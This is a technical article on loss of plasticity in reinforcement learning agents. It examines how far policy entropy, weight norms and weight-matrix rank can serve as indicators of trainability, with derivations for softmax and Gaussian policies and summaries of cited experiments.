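# Policy entropy collapse and weight-matrix rank loss as indicators of reduced trainability in reinforcement learning agents

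## What it means for an agent to stop being trainable, and how to test it directly

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, one or more neural networks determine its behavior. These networks can become harder to train as training goes on, and in bad cases they fail at tasks that a newly initialized copy would learn easily. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Measuring it directly takes a lot of compute, so people who train agents often track quantities that are easier to calculate: the entropy of the policy (how uncertain its choice of action is), the norm of the weights (how large they have grown) and the effective rank of the weight matrices (roughly, how many independent directions a layer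 still uses). To judge how far to trust these quantities, we first need to define "trainable" and find a way to measure it without them.

### Basic terms and moving targets

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. A value function predicts the return that a policy will receive from a given state. A Q-value is the predicted return for a given state and first action. Many agents have two networks, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that represents the value function, and use the critic's predictions to improve the actor.

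In ordinary supervised learning, the target for each input stays fixed. A critic usually learns by bootstrapping instead: its target for a state is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value that the critic itself predicts for the next state. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, point out that changing the critic therefore changes its targets, even if the policy and the inputs stay fixed. Usually the policy and inputs change too, because a better policy takes the agent to different states. The network therefore has to solve a long series of related fitting problems, starting each one with the weights left over from the last.

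The two algorithms that matter most here are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, takes several gradient steps on it, then discards it and collects more. It clips its objective to discourage any one batch from changing the action probabilities too much. SAC stores past experience in a replay buffer, learns from random samples of it, and adds policy entropy to the reward to encourage unpredictable behavior. Much of the earlier work on plasticity used the deep Q-network (DQN), which has no actor. It learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random actions.

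### Four reasons for a flat learning curve

When an agent's return stops rising, the simplest explanation is that it has solved the task and has little left to gain. It may also have stopped exploring. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best can repeat a mediocre routine indefinitely, because it never collects the data from which its network might learn something better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this dilemma of exploration and exploitation. If the network has lost trainability, gradient steps no longer improve its predictions even when it receives informative data. Training may also have diverged, with the critic's errors feeding into its own targets until its value estimates grow without bound.

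A flat return curve does not show whether an agent has lost plasticity or is stuck for another reason, such as poor exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) tried to distinguish these causes using Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Partway through training, the experiment gave the agent freshly initialized trainable layers without changing its predictions at that moment. In Phoenix, the return had stalled completely, and the agent doubled it after the change. In Assault, the return had also stalled completely, but the new layers did not help. At around 2,800 points, that game enters a phase requiring an action the agent had not needed before, so the obstacle was exploration. In Robotank, the agent was already learning normally, and the new layers made no difference. The paper calls lost plasticity its "best interpretation"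 of the improvements, which seems suitably cautious for three random seeds per game.

A fairly simple way to detect divergence is to track the largest Q-value in each training batch. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained SAC on simulated locomotion tasks with noise added to the observations. On a running quadruped with strong noise, the Q-values exploded and training never recovered. Agents also did badly on a walking humanoid, but their Q-values did not explode.

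The four reasons can overlap. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, is a standard example of an exploration problem. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) substantially improved agents' performance on it without improving the exploration method. They added a penalty that kept part of the network's internal features near their initial values. Some of the apparent exploration problem was therefore a failure to learn from the few rewards the agent did find.

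### Defining trainability

Trainability is how quickly and how well a network in its present state can fit a new target. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, turn this into a number. Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with weights θ on the new task, and θₖ the weights after k gradient steps. The k-step gain is

(L(θ) − E[L(θₖ)]) / L(θ),

the expected fraction of the loss that k steps remove. The division matters because a network close to a solution has little loss left to lose, and would otherwise look untrainable. The gain belongs to a network, a task and an optimizer together, never to the weights alone. Nor does a low value have to be permanent: *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), which treats plasticity and trainability as synonyms, allows that a network may enter a region where optimization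 is slow and later leave it.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of plasticity loss and proposed one that covers most earlier ones. It compares a network trained on a series of tasks with a freshly initialized network trained only on the last task. Loss of plasticity is the first network's final loss on that last task minus the second's. Within this definition, some researchers measure error on training data and others measure performance on unseen data. The two measures can disagree. The survey cites experiments in which networks pretrained on shifting data still fitted their training set well but did worse on the test set. *AltNet* (2025) also uses a fresh network for comparison, but it uses the agent's performance as a proxy for plasticity because nobody has identified the underlying cause of its loss.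 This is practical, but four different faults can make performance level off.

Whether a network is judged to have lost plasticity can depend on the baseline. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, trainability rose quickly over the first tasks and then declined. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, saw a similar pattern in language models trained on a rotation of languages. Their largest model, with 314 million non-embedding parameters, became more than 1.5% better at learning an unfamiliar language before it began to get worse. A network whose trainability is declining may have lost plasticity relative to its own best state while still learning better than a newly initialized one.

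### The direct tests and what they cost

The most direct test is to train a fresh network on the same task and compare. Nikishin and colleagues ran a version of this test that involves no exploration. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million, and estimated the returns that each saved policy earned from a sample of states. They then trained one network to fit these sets of values in sequence, with 1,000 iterations for each. The network fitted every set when they reinitialized it before each one, but took longer and longer when it kept its weights, even though the tasks were closely related and one might expect the earlier ones to help. On stored data like this, the test requires one additional fit per checkpoint. With a live agent, it can require a whole second training run, and the fresh agent gathers its own data, so exploration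 affects the comparison again.

A second test measures how well a saved checkpoint can fit random targets. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney took checkpoints of DQN and two of its descendants, drew inputs from the replay buffer, and trained each checkpoint for 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialized network. In most of the Atari games they tried, later checkpoints did modestly worse. The 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues used harder targets, a + sin(10⁵f(x)), where f is a random network and a is the average of the checkpoint's current predictions. The factor of 10⁵ can give even similar inputs very different targets. Adding a keeps fresh networks from getting a head start, because a trained agent's predictions drift away from zero. They ran this test every 5,000 training steps, on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, so every 5,000 steps of training required 20,000 steps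 of testing.

A single offset still doesn't account for the shape of the function the network has learned, so the starting loss varies between checkpoints. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore set each target to the network's own output plus the sine of a random angle, which keeps the starting loss nearly constant. Their score is the fraction of that loss removed in a fixed number of steps. With this probe, they found that SAC's critics lost plasticity mostly very early in training. Random targets still differ from the agent's next targets, and no redesign of the probe fixes this. Lyle and colleagues accept that a different distribution of targets might give different numbers, but defend theirs as the more universal choice.

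The third test is to return the agent to an earlier task. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early large-scale version with Rainbow, a heavily tuned descendant of DQN. The agent cycled through a fixed sequence of five or ten Atari games, typically with 20 million frames per visit, and kept its weights and replay buffer at every switch. An agent that forgot each game completely but could still learn would pass this test, because it would climb back to the same score on every visit. Rainbow mostly learned more slowly and finished lower with each visit, and in some games it eventually failed to improve at all.

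They then measured how far the weights moved during the first half of each visit to the game Alien. By the tenth visit, the movement had fallen to 20% of its first-visit value, compared with 75% for an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames. Weights also stop moving when a network has converged, but the cycling agent's loss had grown large, while the Alien-only agent's loss was falling. The cycling agent's gradients had nearly vanished because fewer than 1% of its units still produced a nonzero output, and a rectified linear unit with zero output passes no gradient to its incoming weights. When the researchers switched to an activation function that keeps about half of the outputs nonzero by construction, the agent matched or beat its first-visit performance in all five games of the shorter sequence.

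Some of the experiments took 50 days and two billion interactions with the environment. That explains why each curve has only five runs, which the paper presents as showing only that loss of plasticity can happen. It may also explain why the plots repeat the first-visit curve for the reset agent, which was never actually trained. When the agents cycled through modes of a single game instead of different games, loss of plasticity was clear in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders.

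Testing a network on a task it has never seen keeps forgetting from confounding the measurement of trainability. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models, using next-word prediction rather than reinforcement learning, on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 40 billion tokens per cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. This test adds an eighth to the amount of training.

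Few people will run tests that take this much compute during routine training. Logging a weight norm or policy entropy takes almost none, and Lyle, Rowland and Dabney proposed the rank of a network's features as a measure of capacity partly because it took much less compute than their own test.

### Correlate, early warning, cause

An indicator can be useful because it correlates with lost trainability, because it changes before trainability falls, or because it causes the loss, so that correcting it restores learning. Each claim needs its own evidence.

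Wang and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints and measured how often each indicator identified the one with the larger one-step gain. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The effective rank of the network's representation was right for 70% of pairs on a slowly changing regression problem and 86% on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. The share of active neurons was right for 67% and 35%, which is worse than chance on the digits. A measure based on the strength and noisiness of the gradient on the new task was right for 99% and 91%. The networks were small and the tasks supervised, so these percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The gradient measure also requires the new task's labels, so it can't be used to predict a loss of trainability before the new task is available.

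They also prove that label-blind measures can fail even without noise. They construct a two-layer network, with n possible inputs, whose representation has an effective rank of n − 2, close to the maximum. Its output weights are zero, and the only two inputs with nonzero targets activate none of its hidden units. Gradient descent cannot reduce its loss at any learning rate. In a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights, one step would, with high probability, remove almost all of the loss. The example is artificial, but it shows that a high effective rank does not guarantee trainability on a particular task.

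An early warning sign must appear before trainability declines, but the suspected signs in the language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not do so consistently. Average parameter size rose steadily in the 53-million-parameter model while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, which was a false alarm. In the 106-million-parameter model, average parameter size fell for a dozen cycles after the decline began. Attention heads that spread their attention almost evenly, another suspected symptom, became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter one.

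Causation is the hardest thing to establish. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents on simple image-based tasks, varying the task, the type of image and the optimizer. They reasoned that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction throughout, but none of the quantities they tested did. Larger weight norms were associated with more plasticity loss when the observations were small color photographs, and with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. The correlation between weight-matrix rank and plasticity also changed sign with the type of image, and the correlation for feature rank changed sign with the reward structure. This is good evidence that no single one of these quantities is a general explanation, but weaker evidence against a quantity that does harm only in some settings or in combination with others.

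Klein and colleagues conclude that the field has found correlations but has rarely established causes, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified. Some researchers blame the critic's moving targets, because inactive neurons accumulate even when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Others blame the changing inputs, because new targets should in principle require changes only to the output layer. Klein and colleagues' survey lists weight norms, gradient norms and sharpness (the steepest curvature of the loss) among the quantities to log. It leaves out feature rank and inactive neurons because they are probably downstream effects, though it also calls its causal chain a set of hypotheses. Interventions are more informative. In one that the survey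 reports, an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss made agents' networks much less sharp, yet periodically resetting the weights earned more reward while leaving sharpness significantly higher.

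## Measuring policy entropy when actions are discrete

Policy entropy is easy to log for an agent with discrete actions, because the agent already computes the probability of every action before it picks one. In a state s, the entropy of the policy π is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all available actions. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. The maximum is 1.386 nats for four actions and 2.890 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick, so the same reading can mean different things for different agents. The exponential of the entropy is easier to compare: it gives the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy. A policy with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.168 nats, equivalent to about 1.18 actions.

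### Estimating the entropy

With only a few actions, one can compute the entropy sum exactly. A language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more, and an exact entropy bonus requires keeping the full list of scores in memory for every token of every response. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the log-probability of the sampled token, which training computes anyway. These log-probabilities can also be used to log entropy, since the average of −ln π(a|s) over sampled actions is an unbiased estimate of it.

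The shortcut is least reliable when entropy is low. Under the policy above, a sample contributes 0.03 nats if the agent takes its usual action and 4.61 if it takes a rare one. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.78 nats, more than four times the true entropy of 0.168, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of that entropy takes about 2,200 independent samples. A batch of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no rare action, in which case the estimate is 0.03. Exact sums are better when they are practical to compute.

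### Averaging over states that change

The logged number is usually an average of H(s) over the states in the latest batch, so it depends on which states the agent visited as well as on how it acts in them. Suppose an agent in a maze has an entropy of 0.1 nats in corridors and 1.2 at junctions. If it spends half its time in each, the average is 0.65. If the maze then changes so that the agent spends 90% of its time in corridors, the average falls to 0.21, even though its action probabilities in corridors and at junctions are unchanged. The average can also rise or fall when what the agent learns in one state leads it to different states afterwards.

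The same problem affects predictions of entropy. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each update to a language model will change its entropy. The paper acknowledges that this estimate ignores how the update changes the text the model will generate, and therefore the contexts in which it will choose later tokens.

When entropy is measured on a fixed set of probe states, any change must come from the policy rather than from a shift in which states the agent visits. One can save a few hundred varied states early in training and compute the current policy's entropy on them at every checkpoint. However, the agent may stop visiting such states, and its behavior there may then drift without affecting its return. It therefore makes sense to log average entropy on both the probe states and the states the agent currently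 visits. If entropy falls on the visited states but holds steady on the probe states, the most likely explanation is that the agent is visiting different states.

### Why policy gradients lower entropy

The cause is easiest to see in a single state with a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, z(a) for each action:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b)).

Increasing z(a) raises the probability of a and lowers all the others. The derivative of π(b) with respect to z(a) is π(a)(1 − π(a)) when b is a, and −π(a)π(b) otherwise. The expected reward is r̄ = Σ_b π(b)r(b), so its derivative is

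∂r̄/∂z(a) = π(a)r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b)r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

The difference r(a) − r̄ is the advantage A(a), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that with many states, the gradient is still probability times advantage, multiplied by a weight for how often the policy visits the state.

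Entropy is the average of −ln π(a), so its derivative follows from the same steps with −ln π(a) in place of the reward:

∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a)(ln π(a) + H).

The quantity −ln π(a) also depends on the logits, but those extra terms cancel because the probabilities always sum to one. A gradient step of size η changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a). To first order, the change in entropy is the sum over actions of the entropy derivative times the change in the logit:

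ΔH ≈ −η Σₐ π(a)(ln π(a) + H) · π(a)A(a) = −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)).

The covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. It appears because the mean of ln π(a) is −H, so the bracketed term is the log-probability minus its mean. Petrenko and colleagues derive an equivalent expression.

Entropy therefore falls when the likelier actions are also the better ones. Suppose the policy is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), with a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the rest. If the first action is rewarded, entropy falls by about 0.053η per step. If one of the others is rewarded, entropy rises at first, by about 0.018η per step, but training eventually makes that action the most likely one, and each step then lowers entropy. If a policy starts out well matched to its task, as a pretrained language model may be, its entropy falls from the first step.

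Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy falls faster because PPO takes several steps on each batch. They also prove that if clipping keeps every action's probability within 20% of its old value, one batch can lower a state's entropy by at most 20%. This limit is weak, since 17 such batches can lower a four-action policy's entropy from 1.386 nats to below 0.168. In practice, PPO's clipping only removes the incentive to move probabilities further and doesn't guarantee that they stay within the range.

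### How well the covariance formula holds

Real networks share weights between states, so a step that helps in one state changes the logits in others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy during training. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the training runs used a different optimizer.

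Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found a case where the formula fails. They rewarded a language model's answers by coin flip, so advantage was unrelated to probability and the predicted change in entropy was zero. Entropy instead fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The formula leaves out clipping and second-order effects, which are the only effects left to change entropy when rewards are random. For two actions without clipping, their second-order calculation predicts that entropy will fall on average if the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82, and rise if the probability is higher.

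YSS and colleagues report more encouraging results. They summed a related first-order estimate over training in four combinations of model and dataset, and its correlation with measured entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.94 before training collapsed. Two slowly drifting curves can easily correlate, so their intervention is better evidence. When they discarded updates with a large positive predicted change, entropy stayed under control in all four settings. When they also discarded those with a large negative predicted change, entropy rose earlier than in ordinary training. The formula seems to predict the direction in which an update pushes entropy reasonably well, but it predicts the exact size of the change poorly.

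### Why a concentrated policy learns slowly

The softmax gradient contains the factor π(a), so an action that the policy almost never takes receives almost no gradient, however good it is. Suppose there are four actions and only the last one earns a reward, of 1. Under a uniform policy, the gradient component for the last action is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875. If the policy has settled on the first action, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the component is 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099, about 19 times smaller. Entropy is 1.386 nats under the uniform policy and 0.168 nats under the settled one.

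| Policy (only the last action earns a reward) | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Gradient component of the last action | Norm of the whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.1875 | 0.217 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.0099 | 0.014 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1.144 | 0.0099 | 0.011 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | 0.97 | 0.168 | 0.0291 | 0.034 |

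A small gradient here can delay learning for a long time. With two actions, exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising the better action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 540 steps. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 5,100. Nothing is wrong with the network, which has no hidden layers to damage, but it would still do badly on a trainability test that used its own policy gradient. A fresh policy would learn much faster.

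The third row of the table shows a failure that entropy does not detect. The policy spreads its probability over three useless actions and has an entropy of 1.144 nats, which looks healthy, yet its gradient is slightly smaller than that of the policy stuck on one action. Entropy is only a rough proxy for what matters, the probability of the action worth learning.

Rounding can make the problem worse. Petrenko and colleagues point out that in single precision, once a token's probability exceeds about 0.9999999, the computer rounds 1 − π(a) to zero and the gradient on that token's logit disappears. This affected 30–40% of tokens in their language models, many of them formatting or programming syntax. Recomputing those terms in 64-bit precision fixes the error, though it made much less difference than their other numerical corrections.

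All of this applies to softmax policies. A Gaussian policy over continuous actions has gradients that grow as it narrows.

### A bound on the gradient, and how loose it is

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, links entropy to learning by proving that the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy. The result assumes a tabular softmax policy, a finite number of steps and per-step rewards between 0 and 1. The bound uses entropy summed over all steps of an episode, whereas most logs report an average per step. The proof uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ −ln x to show that entropy is at least Σₐ π(a)(1 − π(a)), then bounds the derivatives of the softmax by twice that sum.

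The last step of the proof drops the advantages, which can be larger than 1 when an episode gives several rewards. Suppose an agent first chooses between two equally likely actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 at each of ten steps and the other to no reward, and its later actions are almost certain. The gradient norm is about 3.5, while twice the entropy is only 1.4, so the bound fails. The bound holds if the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and 1, as it does when a language model receives a single score for its answer. No advantage can then exceed 1 − π(a) in size, so the gradient norm is at most the entropy, without the factor of two.

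The bound is loose even where it holds. For the policy stuck on the first action, twice the entropy is 0.335, about 24 times the actual gradient norm of 0.014. For the uniform policy, twice the entropy is 2.77, about 13 times the actual norm of 0.217. Entropy near zero guarantees a small gradient, but high entropy does not guarantee a large one, as the third row of the table shows.

### Using noise to escape

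An agent rarely knows the exact gradient, so it estimates the gradient from the actions it takes. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) shows why the randomness of these estimates does little to help the agent escape a bad habit when it uses the usual estimator. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward R, this estimator changes the logit of the chosen action in proportion to (R − b)(1 − π(a)), and every other logit in proportion to −(R − b)π(a), where b is an estimate of the average reward.

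If the policy is stuck at (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the agent nearly always takes the first action. When it does, the gradient estimator multiplies any reward noise by 0.03 for the first logit and by −0.01 for the others. A rare action produces a large update, but the agent stops sampling rare actions as their probabilities approach zero. At full saturation, the mean and variance of the estimate are both zero, so neither signal nor noise changes the policy.

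The alternate estimator changes only the logit of the chosen action, in proportion to R − b. Its expected value is the same when b equals the true average reward, because the terms it leaves out then average to zero. But in the example, a noisy reward now moves the first logit 33 times as much. Near a bad corner, that logit wanders at random until it falls far enough for the agent to try another action. It also wanders near a good corner, but the gradient pulls it back.

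An inaccurate b can help too. If b is higher than every reward, the alternate estimator lowers each logit in proportion to the action's probability, so the most probable action's logit falls fastest. With b fixed at 2 in the four-action example and a small step size, the expected updates lead to the policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which is spread out and already favors the right action. This could be useful after a task changes, because an agent whose old behavior no longer earns reward may still have a high estimate from before. As b becomes accurate, the bias disappears and the policy can settle on the best action. If b is lower than every reward, the bias reverses and pushes the policy away from the spread-out point.

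In their bandit and reinforcement learning experiments, Garg and colleagues found that the alternate estimator matched or beat the usual one. The random walk depends on noisy rewards, so averaging over large batches weakens it, but a high b helps regardless of batch size.

### Solved or stuck

The policies in the second and fourth rows of the table have exactly the same entropy, although one earns 0.01 on average and the other 0.97. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions they belong to. Even a perfect measurement on well-chosen probe states therefore cannot show whether the agent has solved the task or committed prematurely.

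Gradient size also doesn't reliably show whether a policy has settled on success or error. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, give a fallback response for partial reward, or make an error. It proves that the gradient shrinks toward zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, whether that outcome is success or error. In the table, the successful policy has the larger gradient.

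The missing information is the probability that the policy gives to the best action. Shen also shows that, in a one-step task like this one, a policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most its gradient norm divided by that probability. For the successful policy, this bound is 0.035, close to the true shortfall of 0.03. For the stuck policy, it is 1.39, which is useless because the largest possible reward is 1. Computing the bound requires knowing which action is best, and anyone who knew that would have little need for an indicator. In practice, one can instead make the agent take its neglected actions in some of the probe states and see whether its return improves.

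Entropy is a similarly ambiguous indicator in language models. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward experiments, accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose. On harder problems, one model settled into a low-entropy policy without becoming more accurate.

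## Measuring the spread of a Gaussian policy

A robot's joint torques can take any value within a range, so an agent that controls them cannot compute a separate probability for every action. Most such agents draw each action from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. In the simplest version, a neural network outputs the mean action μ(s) for the current state, and a single standard deviation σ sets how widely the sampled actions scatter around that mean in each of the n action dimensions. The entropy of this isotropic Gaussian policy depends only on n and σ:

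H = (n/2) ln(2πeσ²) ≈ n(1.419 + ln σ).

### Reading the number

For an agent with eight joints, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the entropy from 11.35 nats to −7.07. Continuous entropy can be negative because it is the average of minus the logarithm of a probability density, and a density can be greater than 1. The sign changes at σ ≈ 0.242, but nothing special happens to the agent there. The zero point depends on the units, because expressing the same torques in units ten times smaller multiplies σ by ten and adds 18.4 nats. Entropy also falls without limit as σ approaches zero. It therefore makes sense to compare each reading with the agent's own starting value.

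Many agents learn a separate standard deviation, σ, for each action dimension. Suppose an agent has eight dimensions, and σ is 1 in seven of them but has fallen to 0.01 in the eighth. The average σ is 0.88, and the entropy is 6.75 nats, the same as if σ were 0.56 in all eight. Only the separate σ values show that the agent has almost stopped varying its actions in one dimension.

Some agents also squash each sampled action u into the range from −1 to 1 by taking tanh(u). *FastDSAC* (2026) points out that this changes the formula for the log-probability. It also adds the average of ln(1 − tanh²(u)) to the entropy in each dimension. A squashed policy can have low entropy even when σ is large. With one action and a mean of zero, σ = 1 gives an entropy of about 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69, while σ = 10 gives about −10.9 because nearly all actions pile up at the two limits.

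The same σ can produce different amounts of exploration in different robots. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) considers a limb whose joint angles each receive independent noise of fixed variance. It calculates that the variance of the limb's end point is inversely proportional to the number of joints. The policy's entropy is proportional to the number of joints, so a robot with more joints can have higher entropy and still try a narrower range of movements.

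### Why σ tends to fall

Scatter costs reward once the mean action is good. If the reward is −‖a − a*‖², where a* is the best action, the expected reward is −‖μ − a*‖² − nσ², and reducing σ always raises it. More generally, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to ln σ is

E[A(‖ξ‖² − n)],

where A is the advantage and ξ = (a − μ)/σ is the action's distance from the mean in standard deviations. So σ falls when actions close to the mean do better than distant ones. This is the continuous counterpart of the covariance rule for softmax policies.

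A falling σ is appropriate if the agent has solved a task that won't change, but σ can also fall too early. *PPO-CMA* (2018) found that PPO's clipped objective prevents the policy from diverging but can shrink the exploration variance prematurely. It also notes that the most impressive simulated-robot results in the original PPO paper used a hand-tuned linear decay instead of a learned variance.

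*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the policy moves quickly to a narrow peak of high reward and its σ drops. At iteration 10, the policy starts to drift into a region of low reward. It receives no useful signal there, so its mean and σ fluctuate at random, and with a small σ it is very unlikely to sample the peak again. The paper's informal explanation is that Gaussian policy gradients grow as the variance shrinks.

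### How the gradient grows

Grieco and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem about PPO with isotropic Gaussian policies. For a single sample, the gradient of PPO's objective is zero if clipping applies. Otherwise it is the advantage, times the ratio of the action's new probability density to its old one, times the gradient of ln π(a|s). For a Gaussian policy, that last factor is

∇ ln π(a|s) = Jᵀξ/σ,

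where J is the Jacobian of the mean, the matrix of derivatives of each component of the mean action with respect to each weight. If the policy still has the σ with which it collected the data, ξ has a typical size that does not depend on σ. Dividing by σ then makes the gradient larger as σ shrinks, unless J shrinks too. Reaching an optimum does not force J to shrink, since the gradient there can vanish while the mean remains sensitive to the weights.

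The full bound for the average gradient ḡ over N samples is

E‖ḡ‖ ≥ √κ / (4K√(2N)) · (σ_old/σ²) · √(E‖J‖²),

where σ_old is the standard deviation when the agent collected the data. With σ close to σ_old, the right-hand side grows as 1/σ. The factor √N appears because averaging independent samples can cancel some of their gradients. The constant K limits how far a few enormous gradients can dominate the average, which lets the proof move from the squared norm to the norm itself. The constant κ is the average squared gradient of PPO's objective divided by the average squared gradient of ln π(a|s), so it mostly reflects the size of the advantages.

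Grieco and colleagues describe these assumptions as mild because κ and K exist whenever certain averages are finite. But the gradient is only certain to diverge if κ does not shrink toward zero along with σ, which depends on how the agent computes advantages. For example, when the reward is −(a − a*)² for a single action, the sampled actions become nearly identical as σ falls, so their rewards differ less and the advantages shrink in proportion to σ. This cancels the 1/σ factor in the gradient, and each sample's gradient with respect to the mean approaches a finite size of 2dξ², where d is the distance between the mean and a*.

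The cancellation disappears if the agent rescales the advantages in each batch to have unit variance, as many PPO implementations do. Each sample's gradient then grows as 1/σ, with a root-mean-square size of 2.24/σ when the mean is exactly at the best action, even though the average gradient there is zero. As σ shrinks, an agent that has solved its task would therefore receive larger and larger updates that are pure noise. Errors in the critic's predictions can have a similar effect, because they do not shrink with σ. When Grieco and colleagues estimated κ and K during training on a robot task, κ did not collapse and K did not diverge, so the theorem's conclusion seems to apply there.

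At low entropy, a softmax policy's gradients vanish, whereas a Gaussian policy's gradients can grow large enough to move the policy away from a good solution.

### Curvature and the stable step size

The second theorem concerns sharpness. For one sample, the Hessian of PPO's objective with respect to the weights of the mean network is

W · (Jᵀ(ξξᵀ − I)J/σ² + R/σ),

where W is the probability ratio times the advantage (or zero if clipping applies), I is the identity matrix, and R collects the second derivatives of the mean action. The first term dominates when σ is small. To bound its largest eigenvalue, the proof picks the direction in weight space that changes the mean action most and calculates the average squared curvature along it. The resulting lower bound on sharpness grows as 1/σ². It requires that the advantages do not cancel the first term and that the second term does not grow too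 quickly. Grieco and colleagues had no efficient way to estimate the two constants that express these conditions.

Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when its learning rate exceeds two divided by the sharpness. If σ falls tenfold and sharpness grows as 1/σ², the largest stable learning rate falls a hundredfold. A learning rate that is half the limit when σ is 1 would be 50 times the limit when σ is 0.1.

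Suppose an update moves the mean of one action by 0.1. This is a tenth of a standard deviation when σ = 1, and it barely changes which actions the agent takes. When σ = 0.1, the same shift is a full standard deviation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, equals the squared shift divided by 2σ² when only the mean changes. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the divergence by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.5.

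| Quantity | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy with eight action dimensions | 11.35 nats | −7.07 nats |
| Gradient norm, if it grows as 1/σ | 1 (reference) | 10 |
| Sharpness, if it grows as 1/σ² | 1 (reference) | 100 |
| Largest stable learning rate | 1 (reference) | 0.01 |
| KL divergence after moving one mean by 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Grieco and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the learning rate by σ². For plain gradient descent, they also divide the learning rate by the gradient norm. This is unnecessary with the Adam optimizer, which already divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

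The theorem bounds the average sharpness of individual samples, but stability depends on the sharpness of the loss averaged over a batch, where positive and negative curvature from different samples can cancel. In the quadratic example with the mean at the best action, the averaged objective has a curvature of 1.41/σ² when advantages are rescaled, compared with 2 for any σ when they are not. Measurements on whole batches are therefore more informative about stability than the theorem alone.

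### A limit on the Hessian's rank

Grieco and colleagues also prove that the Hessian's approximate rank can fall as σ shrinks. They define this rank as the smallest number of singular values whose sum reaches a chosen fraction of the total. Each sample's 1/σ² term has rank at most n because it is built from the gradients of the n components of the mean action, so the sum over a batch of N samples has rank at most nN. As σ approaches zero, these terms dominate the Hessian, and its approximate rank falls to nN or less.

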